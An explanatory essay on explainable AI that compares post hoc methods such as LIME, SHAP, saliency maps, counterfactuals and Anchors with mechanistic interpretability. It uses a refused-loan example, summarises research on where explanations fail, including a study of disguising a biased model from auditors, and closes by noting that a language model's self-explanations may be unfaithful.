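# Mechanistic interpretability and post hoc explanation of AI decisions

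## What is an explanation of an AI decision, and who needs one?

Banks, hospitals and employers use machine-learning models to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, which scans need a second look and which job applications a person reads. Many of these models are neural networks, and their builders can measure how often a network is right without knowing how it reaches a particular answer. The field of explainable AI (XAI) tries to explain how models reach their answers. Most of its methods work after the fact, using a separate procedure to approximate what the model did. Mechanistic interpretability, a younger field, studies the computation inside the network, and some researchers now propose it as the successor to those methods.

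Whether mechanistic interpretability could replace post hoc explanations depends on what people want an explanation for. An applicant who asks why a lender turned her down may want to know how the computer reached its decision, whether the decision was right, or what she could do to get a different one next year. A good answer to one of these questions can be useless for the others.

### A refused loan

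Imagine an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, owes £12,000 and enters her postcode on an online form. The lender's model receives those three facts and returns one number, an estimate of the probability that she will repay. The lender approves anyone above 0.75. Her number is 0.71, and within seconds she has an email turning her down. (The applicant is invented, but the situation is ordinary enough. As Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's €492,000* (2025) recounts, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial firm nearly €500,000 that year in a case about automated decisions on credit card applications.)

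The model is one stage in the decision pathway, which runs from her records to that email. First, somebody records the facts, and may record them wrongly. If the £12,000 includes a car loan that she paid off in spring, the refusal is a mistake even if the model's arithmetic is perfect. Software then turns the facts into numbers. This is trivial for income, but a postcode is not a quantity, so a developer has to choose a stand-in. It might be a bare label for the district or the share of past borrowers there who defaulted, in which case her neighbours' history becomes part of her application. Only then does the model compute its 0.71. A manager, not the model, set the cut-off of 0.75 by weighing bad debts against lost customers, and she would have got the loan with a cut-off of 0.70. The final stage is the action, which may be automatic or may go through a clerk who can stop it.

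A pathway can also involve more than one company. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes a case that the EU's Court of Justice considered in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit reference agency, predicts how a person will behave from how people with similar characteristics have behaved. It shared an applicant's score with a lender, the lender refused the loan, and the applicant challenged SCHUFA. The court treated the agency's score as a "decision" in its own right. Such an arrangement is awkward for anyone who wants an explanation, because one company holds the model and another holds the rule for using its output.

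### What a trained network is

A neural network does a large amount of simple arithmetic. Suppose the software writes the applicant's income as 0.30 and her debt as 0.12 (both in units of £100,000) and enters a 1 for her postcode district. One unit in the network might multiply income by 4, debt by −5 and the district by −0.4, and add the results: 1.2 − 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the total were negative, the unit would output zero. The 0.2 is an activation, a number the network computes for this one applicant. The multipliers are the network's weights, or parameters, and they stay the same for every applicant. A layer is a row of such units. Each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs, and the last layer produces the probability.

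A training algorithm, not a person, sets the 4 and the −5. Developers typically start with random weights and feed in past loans whose outcomes they know. The algorithm then adjusts each weight many thousands of times, in whichever direction reduces the error. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability by Barez, Wu and colleagues, makes the point that people therefore specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

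Before a network can process text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, each layer computes something from these lists and adds the result back to them, so each list accumulates the output of all the layers so far. If the lender used a language model to read the applicant's covering letter, the model would produce a separate set of activations for every token at every layer. According to Barez and colleagues, most mechanistic research is done on transformers. Researchers have therefore developed these methods mainly on models unlike the small network in the loan example, which scores three figures from a form.

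The designers have all of these numbers but cannot understand the network just by reading them. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, explains why by comparing a network with ordinary software. Programmers write readable source code and then compile it into a binary file that people mostly cannot read. Training goes straight from an objective to the finished network, without any source code. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah likens the weights to a compiled program, the activations to the program's memory while it runs, and the researcher to an engineer trying to work out what the program does without the names of its variables.

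Size is part of the difficulty. The largest language models already had hundreds of billions of parameters when Olah wrote, though he points out that operating systems are huge too and engineers eventually make sense of them. He worries more that the parameters may not divide into parts that mean anything separately. The toy unit above shows why. It gives 0.2 both for an applicant with an income of £30,000 and debts of £12,000 and for one in the same district who earns £90,000 and owes £60,000 (3.6 − 3.0 − 0.4). Bankers have no word for what these two applicants share, and what the 0.2 contributes depends on what later layers do with it. In large networks, researchers routinely find single units that respond to several apparently unrelated things, and they call such units polysemantic.

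### Working from outside, looking inside, or building a model people can read

A post hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output made after the fact, usually from inputs and outputs alone or by fitting a simpler approximation. For example, an analyst might vary the applicant's income and debt, observe how the output of 0.71 changes, and summarise the pattern. Mechanistic interpretability also comes after training, but it studies the network's internal computations to find out how they produce its behaviour. Researchers test their explanations by changing an activation or a component and observing what happens to the output. An inherently interpretable model needs neither method, because its builders design it so that people can understand its decisions by reading its structure. The classic example is a points card that adds a set amount for income and subtracts a set amount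 for debt.

A lender weighing only three facts could use a points card. The usual argument for an opaque network is that it predicts better. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha (2019) illustrate this argument with a graph on which the most accurate methods are the hardest to explain. They call the graph notional, and it sketches only a general tendency, so it cannot show whether a particular lender would lose accuracy by using the card.

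Researchers use these labels inconsistently. Many treat "explainable" and "interpretable" as synonyms. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) count four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" in use, from a strict one that requires claims about cause and effect inside the network to a loose one that covers any interpretability research. The definition above is the strict one. It matches Barez and colleagues' two conditions, that an analysis should examine the model's internals and establish causes by intervening on them.

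"Feature" causes more trouble because it has two meanings, often used in the same document. In statistics and most writing on post hoc methods, a feature is an input to the model, such as income. In mechanistic work, it is a pattern inside the network that represents something, usually a direction in the network's activations (a particular mixture of many units). Barez and colleagues write of "input features" when discussing post hoc methods, then define a feature as an internal structure that goes along with a concept and affects the model's behaviour. Olah admits that a satisfying definition is surprisingly hard to find. Defining a feature as a property people can name excludes anything a network represents that people have no name for, while defining it as any function of the input includes arbitrary mixtures such as "car or cat". From here on, income, debt and postcode are input variables,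 and "feature" means only the internal pattern.

### A convincing reason can be false

Suppose the lender's email tells the applicant that her debts are too high for her income. The reason sounds sensible, and she believes it. Now suppose a developer runs the model again with her debt set to zero, and the probability rises only from 0.71 to 0.72. He restores the debt, changes her postcode to the one across the river, and gets 0.78. Her debt hardly affected the result, but the different postcode would have got her approved. If she spends two years paying off the £12,000 and applies again with nothing else changed, the lender will refuse her again.

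The email is plausible, meaning that it convinces people, but it is not faithful, meaning that it does not accurately describe what the model computed. An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of somebody who thinks a person trustworthy because that person is a Capricorn. This may be exactly right as an account of the belief, even if the belief is silly. Similarly, heavy debt may make people more likely to default, but the lender's email would still be a false account of this model's output. A faithful explanation does not justify a decision either. "Your postcode" is the true reason here, and the applicant may well think it a disgraceful one.

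Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, draw the stronger conclusion that if people need a simpler stand-in for a model, the stand-in must be unfaithful or nobody knows how faithful it is. They argue that if it matched the original in every respect, the original would no longer be a black box and nobody would need the stand-in. That seems right about a stand-in for a whole model. It has much less force against a narrow claim about one person, such as "with the other postcode she would have scored 0.78", which anyone with access to the model can check by running it again. Such a claim can be exactly right without showing anything about how the model computes the score from its inputs.

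### Who is asking

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts the people who want explanations into developers, validators, operators and subjects. For the loan, these are the engineers who built the model, the auditors who check it, the decision-makers who act on its output, and the applicant.

| Audience | Knowledge of lending | Knowledge of the technology | Purpose of the explanation |
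|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Low | High | To analyse, debug and improve the model |
| Auditors | Medium | Medium | To assess fairness, robustness and compliance with the rules |
| Decision-makers | High | Low | To use the output in deciding a case |
| Decision subjects | Low | Low | To understand, contest or come to trust a decision about them |

A developer wants to know whether the model generally relies on postcode, and how. An auditor wants to know whether the model uses postcode as a proxy for ethnicity across thousands of refusals, and an explanation of one applicant's refusal is almost no use for that. The loan officer, who has a score of 0.71 on her screen and more cases waiting, wants to know whether to overrule the model in this case. One person can hold several of these roles, as Dhar and colleagues note; for example, a developer may also audit the model.

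Wachter and colleagues distinguish three aims an explanation can serve for the person subject to a decision: understanding the decision, contesting it, and learning what would have to change for a better result. Contesting a decision means challenging it as wrong in order to have it reversed. The third aim, recourse, means accepting the decision and changing one's circumstances to get a different one. In their example, the explanation is that a lender refused a woman because she earned £30,000 and would have approved her at £45,000. This is useful for recourse. It also helps her contest the decision if the lender has her income wrong, because she can see the figure and object to it. It helps her far less if the figure is correct and she thinks the rule is unfair.

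Wachter and colleagues also maintain that none of the three aims depends on explaining a system's internal logic. If they are right, mechanistic interpretability has little to offer the applicant directly, however good it becomes. Dhar and colleagues largely agree. They assign the two mechanistic methods on their list to developers alone and recommend counterfactuals (statements like "had you earned £45,000") for everybody else, though they allow that auditors may sometimes need evidence from inside the model. They illustrate their framework with an imagined case, so it offers a judgement about who could use each method, not evidence of what applicants did with either kind of explanation.

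### How the two fields arose

Research on explaining AI systems is decades old, but its current name and much of its momentum came from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for prospective contractors, Gunning (2016) listed the questions users ask of an opaque system, including "Why did you do that?", "When can I trust you?" and "How do I correct an error?". He expected to fund eight to twelve development teams at roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year each. The programme began in 2017 with eleven such teams and ended in 2021, according to XAITK, a toolkit project that grew out of it.

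The user in Gunning's briefing is someone who relies on a system's output to do a job, such as an intelligence analyst sifting video or an operator sending out a drone. In the loan example, that person is the loan officer, and the scheme has no counterpart to the applicant. Correcting errors is also marginal. The briefing's list of aims puts "(perhaps)" after this aim, and the evaluation plan marks it as "extra credit".

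Gunning and Aha describe three strategies in DARPA's plan for explainable AI: altering deep networks so that they learn more explainable features, building models with a readable structure, and inferring an approximate model from a black box by experiment. Only the last is post hoc in the usual sense. Afroogh and colleagues nevertheless hold that DARPA pushed post hoc methods into the mainstream by funding techniques such as LIME, which fits a simple model around a single decision, and that inherently interpretable models became an afterthought. But Gunning and Aha cite LIME, which dates from 2016, as promising work that already existed when they made their plans, so DARPA probably gave money and a name to something already under way.

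The law also added to the demand for explanations. In April 2016 the European Union adopted the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR). *Recital 71*, a passage of its non-binding preamble reproduced by ISW Legal, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision that people should have the right not to be subject to. Whether the regulation required anyone to explain such a refusal was disputed for years. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that it created no binding right to an explanation. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that a person is entitled to an explanation that enables her to understand and challenge the decision, as reported by IDPC, Malta's data protection authority. Companies, meanwhile, wanted explanations they could hand over. Methods that need only inputs and outputs work with almost any model and reveal few trade secrets,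 which presumably helped make them popular.

Mechanistic interpretability got its name from people who were dissatisfied with such methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the term to Olah, who first used it publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of articles about image classifiers that OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021. In image work at the time, interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classifier's output. Olah has said that he wanted a term to distinguish the analysis of circuits, the connected components that carry out a task inside a network, from those maps, at a time when other researchers were publishing more and more evidence against them. Researchers who studied language had been examining the insides of their networks since at least 2016, often with similar techniques. Olah's circle largely worked without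 these researchers when it turned to language models in 2021, which is one reason the vocabulary is still muddled.

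## How do post hoc explanations work, and where do they fail?

When the developer in the loan example changed the applicant's postcode and ran the model again, her estimated probability of repayment rose from 0.71 to 0.78. Most post hoc methods are more systematic versions of that experiment. LIME, SHAP and saliency maps give each input variable a number, called an attribution, for its part in the output. Counterfactual explanations give a changed input that would have led to a different decision, and Anchors gives a rule that is enough to determine the decision. All five were available by 2018, and the best-known tests of them appeared between 2018 and 2022. Theoretical work in 2025 and 2026 has mostly concerned which failures a better method could fix and which are unavoidable.

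### LIME: a simple model around one decision

A complicated model may behave simply near a single case, just as a short stretch of a curve is almost straight. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, used this idea to build LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). In one of their examples, a classifier sorts online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". To explain its label for one post, LIME makes thousands of copies with random words deleted and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a simpler model, a weighted sum of a few words, to the classifier's outputs, counting the copies most like the original most heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation. For a loan form, the software adds random noise to the figures instead of deleting words.

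As a formula, the explanation is the simple model g that minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here f is the classifier, z is one altered copy of the post x, and z′ lists the words that the copy still contains. The bracket is the simple model's error on that copy. The weight π_x(z) equals exp(−D(x,z)²/σ²), so it shrinks as the copy's distance D from the original grows. Ω(g) excludes any simple model g that uses more than a set number of words. An analyst has to choose σ, which sets the width of the neighbourhood, and a different width can produce a different explanation.

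LIME exposed a defect in a classifier that had seemed trustworthy because it labelled 94% of unseen posts correctly. The classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the posts' headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier got only 57.3% right.

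Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's accuracy on classifiers simple enough to read directly, which used at most ten words for any one text. LIME recovered more than 90% of the words these classifiers used. This is reassuring, but LIME is meant for models that people can't read directly. For those models, they acknowledge that if the output is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear approximation.

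### SHAP: sharing out the result

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods produce explanations of the same form, a base value plus one number for each input variable. Their own method, SHAP, chooses the numbers with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly among players. Here the players are the input variables, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for a given person and its average output.

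A second lender might use a model that takes only income and postcode and returns a probability of approval. The model's average output over all applicants is 0.60, so that is an analyst's best guess for an applicant he knows nothing about. For one applicant, the expected output is 0.50 if he knows only her income, 0.40 if he knows only her postcode, and 0.35 if he knows both. How much of the fall from 0.60 to 0.35 is due to income depends on which he learns first, so SHAP averages each feature's contribution over the possible orders.

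| Order | Change from income | Change from postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then postcode | 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10 | 0.35 − 0.50 = −0.15 |
| Postcode, then income | 0.35 − 0.40 = −0.05 | 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | −0.075 | −0.175 |

The two values sum to −0.25, which is exactly the fall from 0.60 to 0.35. For any number of variables, the SHAP value of variable i is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

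F is the full set of variables, S is the set of variables the analyst already knows when he learns i, and v(S) is the expected output given S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two variables, this share is always one half.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values have three properties. They sum to the output (local accuracy), they are zero for an absent variable, and a variable's value never falls when the model changes so that the variable contributes more. This uniqueness has helped to make SHAP popular, but it holds only for a given definition of v(S), and there is more than one. The model cannot run with the postcode left blank, so the software fills in other applicants' postcodes and averages the outputs. If it draws from all applicants, it produces unrealistic combinations, such as a cleaner on the minimum wage living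 in the most expensive street in the city. If it draws only from applicants with a similar income, the combinations are realistic, but a variable the model ignores can get a nonzero value. Suppose the model uses postcode alone. Learning that somebody is poor still lowers the expected output, because poor people tend to live in certain postcodes, so income gets a negative SHAP value.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the second way, but to make the calculation practical they treated the input variables as independent, which amounts to the first. Two variables give four sets, but twenty give more than a million, so their Kernel SHAP runs the model on a sample of sets and estimates the values with a weighted regression like LIME's.

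### Saliency maps

Because a neural network runs on arithmetic, a computer can calculate how much its output would change if one pixel of an image became slightly brighter. This rate of change is the gradient, ∂S/∂x, where S is the score for a class such as "bird" and x is the image. To make a saliency map, software runs the image through the network, works backwards through the layers to get the gradient for every pixel, and displays the largest values as bright spots. Unlike LIME, this method needs access to the network's weights, but the map still summarizes how the output depends on the input.

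Plain gradient maps tend to be noisy. They can also mislead when a network is so confident that no small change to the image matters. Integrated Gradients deals with the second problem by adding up the gradients along a path from a blank image x̄ to the real one:

$$(x-\bar{x})\int_0^1 G\bigl(\bar{x}+t\,(x-\bar{x})\bigr)\,dt$$

G(u) is the gradient at an image u, and t runs from 0 at the blank image to 1 at the real one. SmoothGrad averages the maps for many noisy copies of an image. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network, which gives crisp pictures. GradCAM takes the gradient at the last convolutional layer, which is the last layer that scans the image for local patterns. It therefore marks regions instead of pixels.

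Researchers had largely judged these maps by whether they looked right. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on what the network had learned. They took trained networks, including Google's image classifier Inception v3, and replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, until none were left. A map that depends on what the network learned should change as those weights are replaced. Plain gradient maps and GradCAM maps did change. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, and from a hybrid of it with GradCAM, stayed the same throughout. Integrated Gradients fell in between. Its map of a junco, a small songbird, still showed the bird's shape after several rounds of randomization, although the pattern of positive and negative values had lost all correlation with the original almost at once.

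In another experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a zero might be labelled "seven", and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of the digit. An edge detector, which is an image filter that involves no trained model, produces strikingly similar pictures. The outline of a bird in a saliency map may therefore come from the photograph, even though a viewer will naturally conclude that the network relied on the bird.

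*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that this result depends on the task. When an image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random network. So the original test does not rule out Guided Backpropagation for every use. But passing the test does not show that a map is correct, since nobody has the correct map to compare it with.

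### Counterfactuals and Anchors

A counterfactual explanation dispenses with attributions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's method searches for an input x′ that would have produced the desired output y′ while differing as little as possible from the real input x:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

The first term penalises any x′ whose output differs from y′, and the software raises λ until the output is close enough. The second term keeps the change small by penalising distance from the original input. For the applicant who scored 0.71, y′ would be the cut-off of 0.75, and the search might return an income of £34,000 with everything else unchanged.

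Somebody has to define a "small" change when one variable is in pounds and another is a place. Wachter and colleagues scale each variable by how much it typically varies between people, but their formula doesn't account for moving house being harder than paying off a credit card, or for nobody being able to become younger. Several quite different changes may also be equally small. A counterfactual is easy to check, though, by running the model on x′. Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025) write in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* that counterfactuals can give end-users something to act on but don't meet the needs of a developer who has to correct the model.

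Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2018, works in the opposite direction. It looks for conditions that are enough to keep the decision the same whatever happens to the other variables. A rule A is an anchor for the input x if

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\cdot\mid A)}\bigl[\mathbf{1}\{f(z)=f(x)\}\bigr]\ \ge\ \tau$$

At least a share τ (say 95%) of the altered inputs z that satisfy the rule must get the same decision. The algorithm starts with an empty rule and adds conditions one at a time, testing each candidate rule on a sample of altered inputs. Among the rules that reach τ, it selects the one that covers the most cases. For example, the rule might be that applicants with an income below £32,000 and a postcode in this district are refused. Such a rule has a clear scope, unlike an attribution. But the 95% is measured on altered applicants that the software generated, so it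 may not hold for real applicants.

### Hiding a biased model

The artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP use to test a model also create a security problem. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) imagined a company that wants to use a discriminatory model but has to let customers or a regulator query it. They found that LIME's altered inputs look quite unlike real records, so the company can train a classifier to distinguish them. It can then send real people's records to the biased model and artificial-looking inputs to a harmless one. LIME and SHAP mostly query the harmless model, so their explanations mostly describe that model's behavior.

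Slack and colleagues' biased models based their decisions only on race or gender, while their harmless models relied on a decoy variable unrelated to either.

| Dataset | Basis of the biased model | Cases in which the decoy replaced it at the top of LIME's ranking | The same for SHAP | Decisions on real records that survived the SHAP disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (6,172 US defendants) | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
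| Communities and Crime (1,994 US communities) | Race | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit (1,000 loan applicants) | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The last column matters because a disguise is no use to the company if it changes the decisions the company wanted to make. Against LIME, the combined model treated every real record exactly as the biased model did. Against SHAP, the disguise changed between 9% and 25% of decisions. SHAP was also harder to fool when the harmless model used two decoys. Its values must sum to the output, which spreads them over several variables, so the decoys displaced race in only about 70% of cases.

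All of this takes deliberate fraud, so it doesn't imply that an honest lender's SHAP values are wrong. But it means a regulator cannot clear a lender based on LIME or SHAP results obtained by querying the model from outside. Researchers have continued to propose defences, including *SHLIME* (2025).

### Why the methods disagree

Two explanations of the same decision can conflict even when neither is fraudulent. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 routinely used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

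To measure how often explanation methods disagree, Krishna and colleagues applied six of them (LIME, Kernel SHAP and four based on gradients) to models trained on four datasets and compared the methods in pairs. For a neural network trained on data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs ranked the input variables in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered (a rank correlation of 0.90), but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, compared pixel by pixel, had a correlation of only 0.001.

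In one study, researchers showed about two dozen practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Suppose a model multiplies debt by −5, as the unit in the previous section did. The gradient for debt is −5 for every applicant. If the variables are independent, the SHAP value is −5 times the amount by which an applicant's debt exceeds the average. An applicant with exactly average debt therefore gets a SHAP value of zero for debt, even though her score is more sensitive to debt than to any other variable. Both numbers are correct, and people usually call both "importance". A loan officer who sees only a bar chart can't tell which of the two it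 shows.

Correlated variables cause a deeper kind of disagreement. Income and postcode tend to go together, so a lender could train two equally accurate models on the same records, one relying mainly on income and the other mainly on postcode. A faithful ranking of the variables would put income first for one model and postcode first for the other. The main reason given for a refusal could then change when the lender retrained its model, even if every decision stayed the same. A ranking that never changed would be wrong for one of the models, and the lender could avoid both problems only by leaving the two variables unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves more generally that when input variables are correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The paper's proof has a four-line core and has been verified by computer.

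*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that ordinary attributions fail even for extremely simple functions that contain just one group of correlated inputs. It proposes scoring the group as a whole. The applicant would then learn that income and postcode together lowered her score by 0.25. This avoids an arbitrary split, but it is less useful to her if she thinks only one of the two is a fair consideration.

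### What an attribution leaves open

A higher income would not necessarily help an applicant whose income has a SHAP value of −0.10, although she will probably infer from the value that it would. Suppose two lenders use models whose only input is income. At both, the average output is 0.60 and an applicant earning £30,000 gets 0.50, so her SHAP value is −0.10. Someone earning £32,000 gets 0.55 at the first lender and 0.45 at the second. People on much higher incomes get slightly more at the second lender than at the first, which keeps its average at 0.60. A £2,000 pay rise would therefore help the applicant at the first lender and hurt her at the second, even though her explanation is the same at both.

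*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this is a general weakness of methods that are both "complete" and "linear". A complete method's attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and a baseline. A linear method treats each variable separately whenever the model does. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

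The proof treats the user as someone running a statistical test. Using only the attributions, she must decide between two hypotheses about the model near her own case, such as "raising this variable raises the output" and "raising it lowers the output". If the range of possible models is moderately rich, as it is for ordinary neural networks, no decision rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing for every model she might face. The same is true if she wants to know whether the model responds to a variable at all, so an attribution of zero does not show that the variable is irrelevant. Bilodeau and colleagues point to research on clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain rules about who may join a trial had no effect on the survival result.

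The models that defeat SHAP in the proof might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance, both in theory for a family of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. They found that the methods could still fail. Two narrow exceptions are that attributions work for linear models and that a plain gradient correctly gives the effect of a tiny change. For everything else, they advise deciding what one wants to know and then running the model many times on inputs that bear on it, as the developer did by changing the postcode in the loan example.

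In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) extend doubts about post hoc explanations to counterfactuals and Anchors. They examine how much an explanation narrows down what the model could be. Before seeing the explanation, a person knows the model's output for one case and perhaps its general type, and many functions are compatible with that information. They call an explanation informative if the functions still possible after seeing it are less complex as a group than those possible before, where complexity means roughly how well such functions could fit random noise. A gradient describes a smooth function at a single point, but the function could do almost anything elsewhere, so the remaining functions are as complex as before. Günther and colleagues prove similar results for counterfactuals on smooth functions, and for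 SHAP and Anchors on decision trees of unlimited depth.

They also show what would fix the problem. Suppose the lender guarantees that the score never moves by more than 0.02 for each £1,000 of income. An applicant who learns that she would score 0.75 at £34,000 then also knows that she would score at least 0.73 at £33,000. Without the guarantee, the lender might approve her at £34,000 and refuse her at £35,000. Limits on how fast the score can change make counterfactuals informative, as shallow trees do for SHAP and Anchors. A developer could also attest that an explanation holds for a whole region around the case.

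Günther and colleagues go too far, though, when they conclude that explanations of complex models otherwise provide no tangible information. "With the other postcode you would have scored 0.78" describes the model at only one point, but it rules out every model that would have given a different score there. The set of remaining models is almost as complex as before, yet this may be the fact the applicant wants. The result is a much bigger problem for anyone, such as an auditor, who hopes to learn how a model generally behaves from a handful of individual explanations.

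### Do people decide better with an explanation?

An explanation could help or mislead people whether or not it is mathematically sound. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so that it learned to detect snow. The students saw ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and said whether they trusted it and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered again.

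| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change was large, but no comparison group simply looked at the pictures twice, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. The flaw was also unusually easy to see once the explanation had marked the snow. In another experiment, people who were not experts in machine learning used LIME to choose words to delete from the religion classifier. Each of the three rounds used new people, who spent under four minutes on average. The classifiers from the last round worked considerably better on new web pages.

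Later studies have had mixed results. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) collects several. In the most favourable, Senoner and colleagues (2024) found that radiologists identified lung lesions on chest x-rays 4.7 percentage points more accurately when saliency maps accompanied the AI system's output. With the maps, experts were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Wang and Yin (2021) found that explanations helped people predict how changing a model's inputs would change its output.

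Other results that Hatherley and colleagues cite are discouraging. Vered and colleagues (2023) found that explanations did not reduce automation bias, the habit of accepting a computer's suggestion instead of looking for oneself, and sometimes made it worse. Jesus and colleagues (2021) found that in some cases people and AI together performed worse with explanations than without them. In a study by Eiband and colleagues (2019), placebo explanations, which contained no information about the recommendation, produced about as much self-reported trust as real ones. Trust is therefore a poor measure of an explanation's quality, even though DARPA's programme and much of the research after it aimed to increase trust.

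Explanations probably helped the radiologists because they could check them. A saliency map highlights a patch of the x-ray, and a radiologist can look there for a lesion. A loan officer who learns that postcode contributed −0.175 has nothing comparable to look at. The studies of decision-making also concern people who act on a model's output. As Hatherley and colleagues describe them, none measured whether an explanation helped someone subject to a decision get a mistake corrected.

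The design of an explanation may matter as much as the method that generates it. Afroogh and colleagues cite Hoffman's review of 34 explainable systems published between 2019 and 2021. He selected them from 165 articles, keeping only those in which a machine had actually generated the explanations. He sorted the systems into seven levels, from those that point out surface details of the input to interactive ones that adapt to the user. Interactive explanations helped people understand a system most, but they were also the rarest. Afroogh and colleagues take the review as evidence that explaining black boxes was the wrong goal. It could equally be a reason to build more interactive explanations.

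### The case for approximate explanations

Hatherley and colleagues argue that post hoc explanations can be useful even though they only approximate what a model computes. Science uses many false but helpful models, such as idealisations and thought experiments. A doctor who can predict how a diagnosis would change with a different blood pressure has some grasp of how the system works, even if she knows nothing about its layers. Patients and colleagues also rely on doctors' accounts of their own reasoning, which are often inaccurate. Hatherley and colleagues see no reason to hold a machine's explanation to a higher standard. To limit overreliance, they propose small obstacles, such as making clinicians wait 30 seconds or record their own judgement before they see the system's advice.

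The comparison with doctors is partly fair. But people can question a doctor further and know something of her record, and she will not usually give opposite reasons for the same diagnosis, whereas different explanation tools can do so for the same AI decision. Hatherley and colleagues themselves recommend giving clinicians other information alongside the explanation, such as how reliable the system is and where it is known to fail. That makes the explanation one piece of evidence among several, a more modest role than its inventors intended.

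*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) makes a related case for using post hoc explanations in science. If an attribution suggests that a certain protein matters to a disease, researchers can test the protein. It makes little difference that the attribution was approximate, because the experiment settles the question. Oh calls this "mediated understanding" and adds that an explanation should state the limits within which it is true ("bounded factivity"). Citing Bilodeau and colleagues, Oh restricts the argument to methods that do better than random attribution. Critics of SHAP would dispute that it meets this condition in many of its uses.

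Both defences depend on somebody who can check the explanation against an x-ray or an experiment. If the explanation is wrong, a laboratory wastes one test. The refused applicant is worse off because she usually has no way to run the lender's model, so she may act on a false reason and not find out until she applies again.

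## Can a language model explain its own decision?

If the lender's model is a language model, a clerk can ask it for its reasons. Suppose it reads an applicant's form and covering letter and outputs "refuse". If the clerk asks why, the model writes a fluent paragraph about the applicant's debts. This explanation is much easier to read than a list of SHAP values, and the clerk can ask follow-up questions. But the model generates the explanation in the same way as any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation describes the computation that produced "refuse".

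### Reasons after the answer and reasoning before it

A language model generates text one token at a time. When asked "Why?", it computes a likely continuation of the conversation so far, including its own "refuse". A stranger could do much the same by reading the form, seeing the refusal and guessing a respectable reason. The model's reason is therefore also a post hoc explanation, and coming from the model does not make it faithful.

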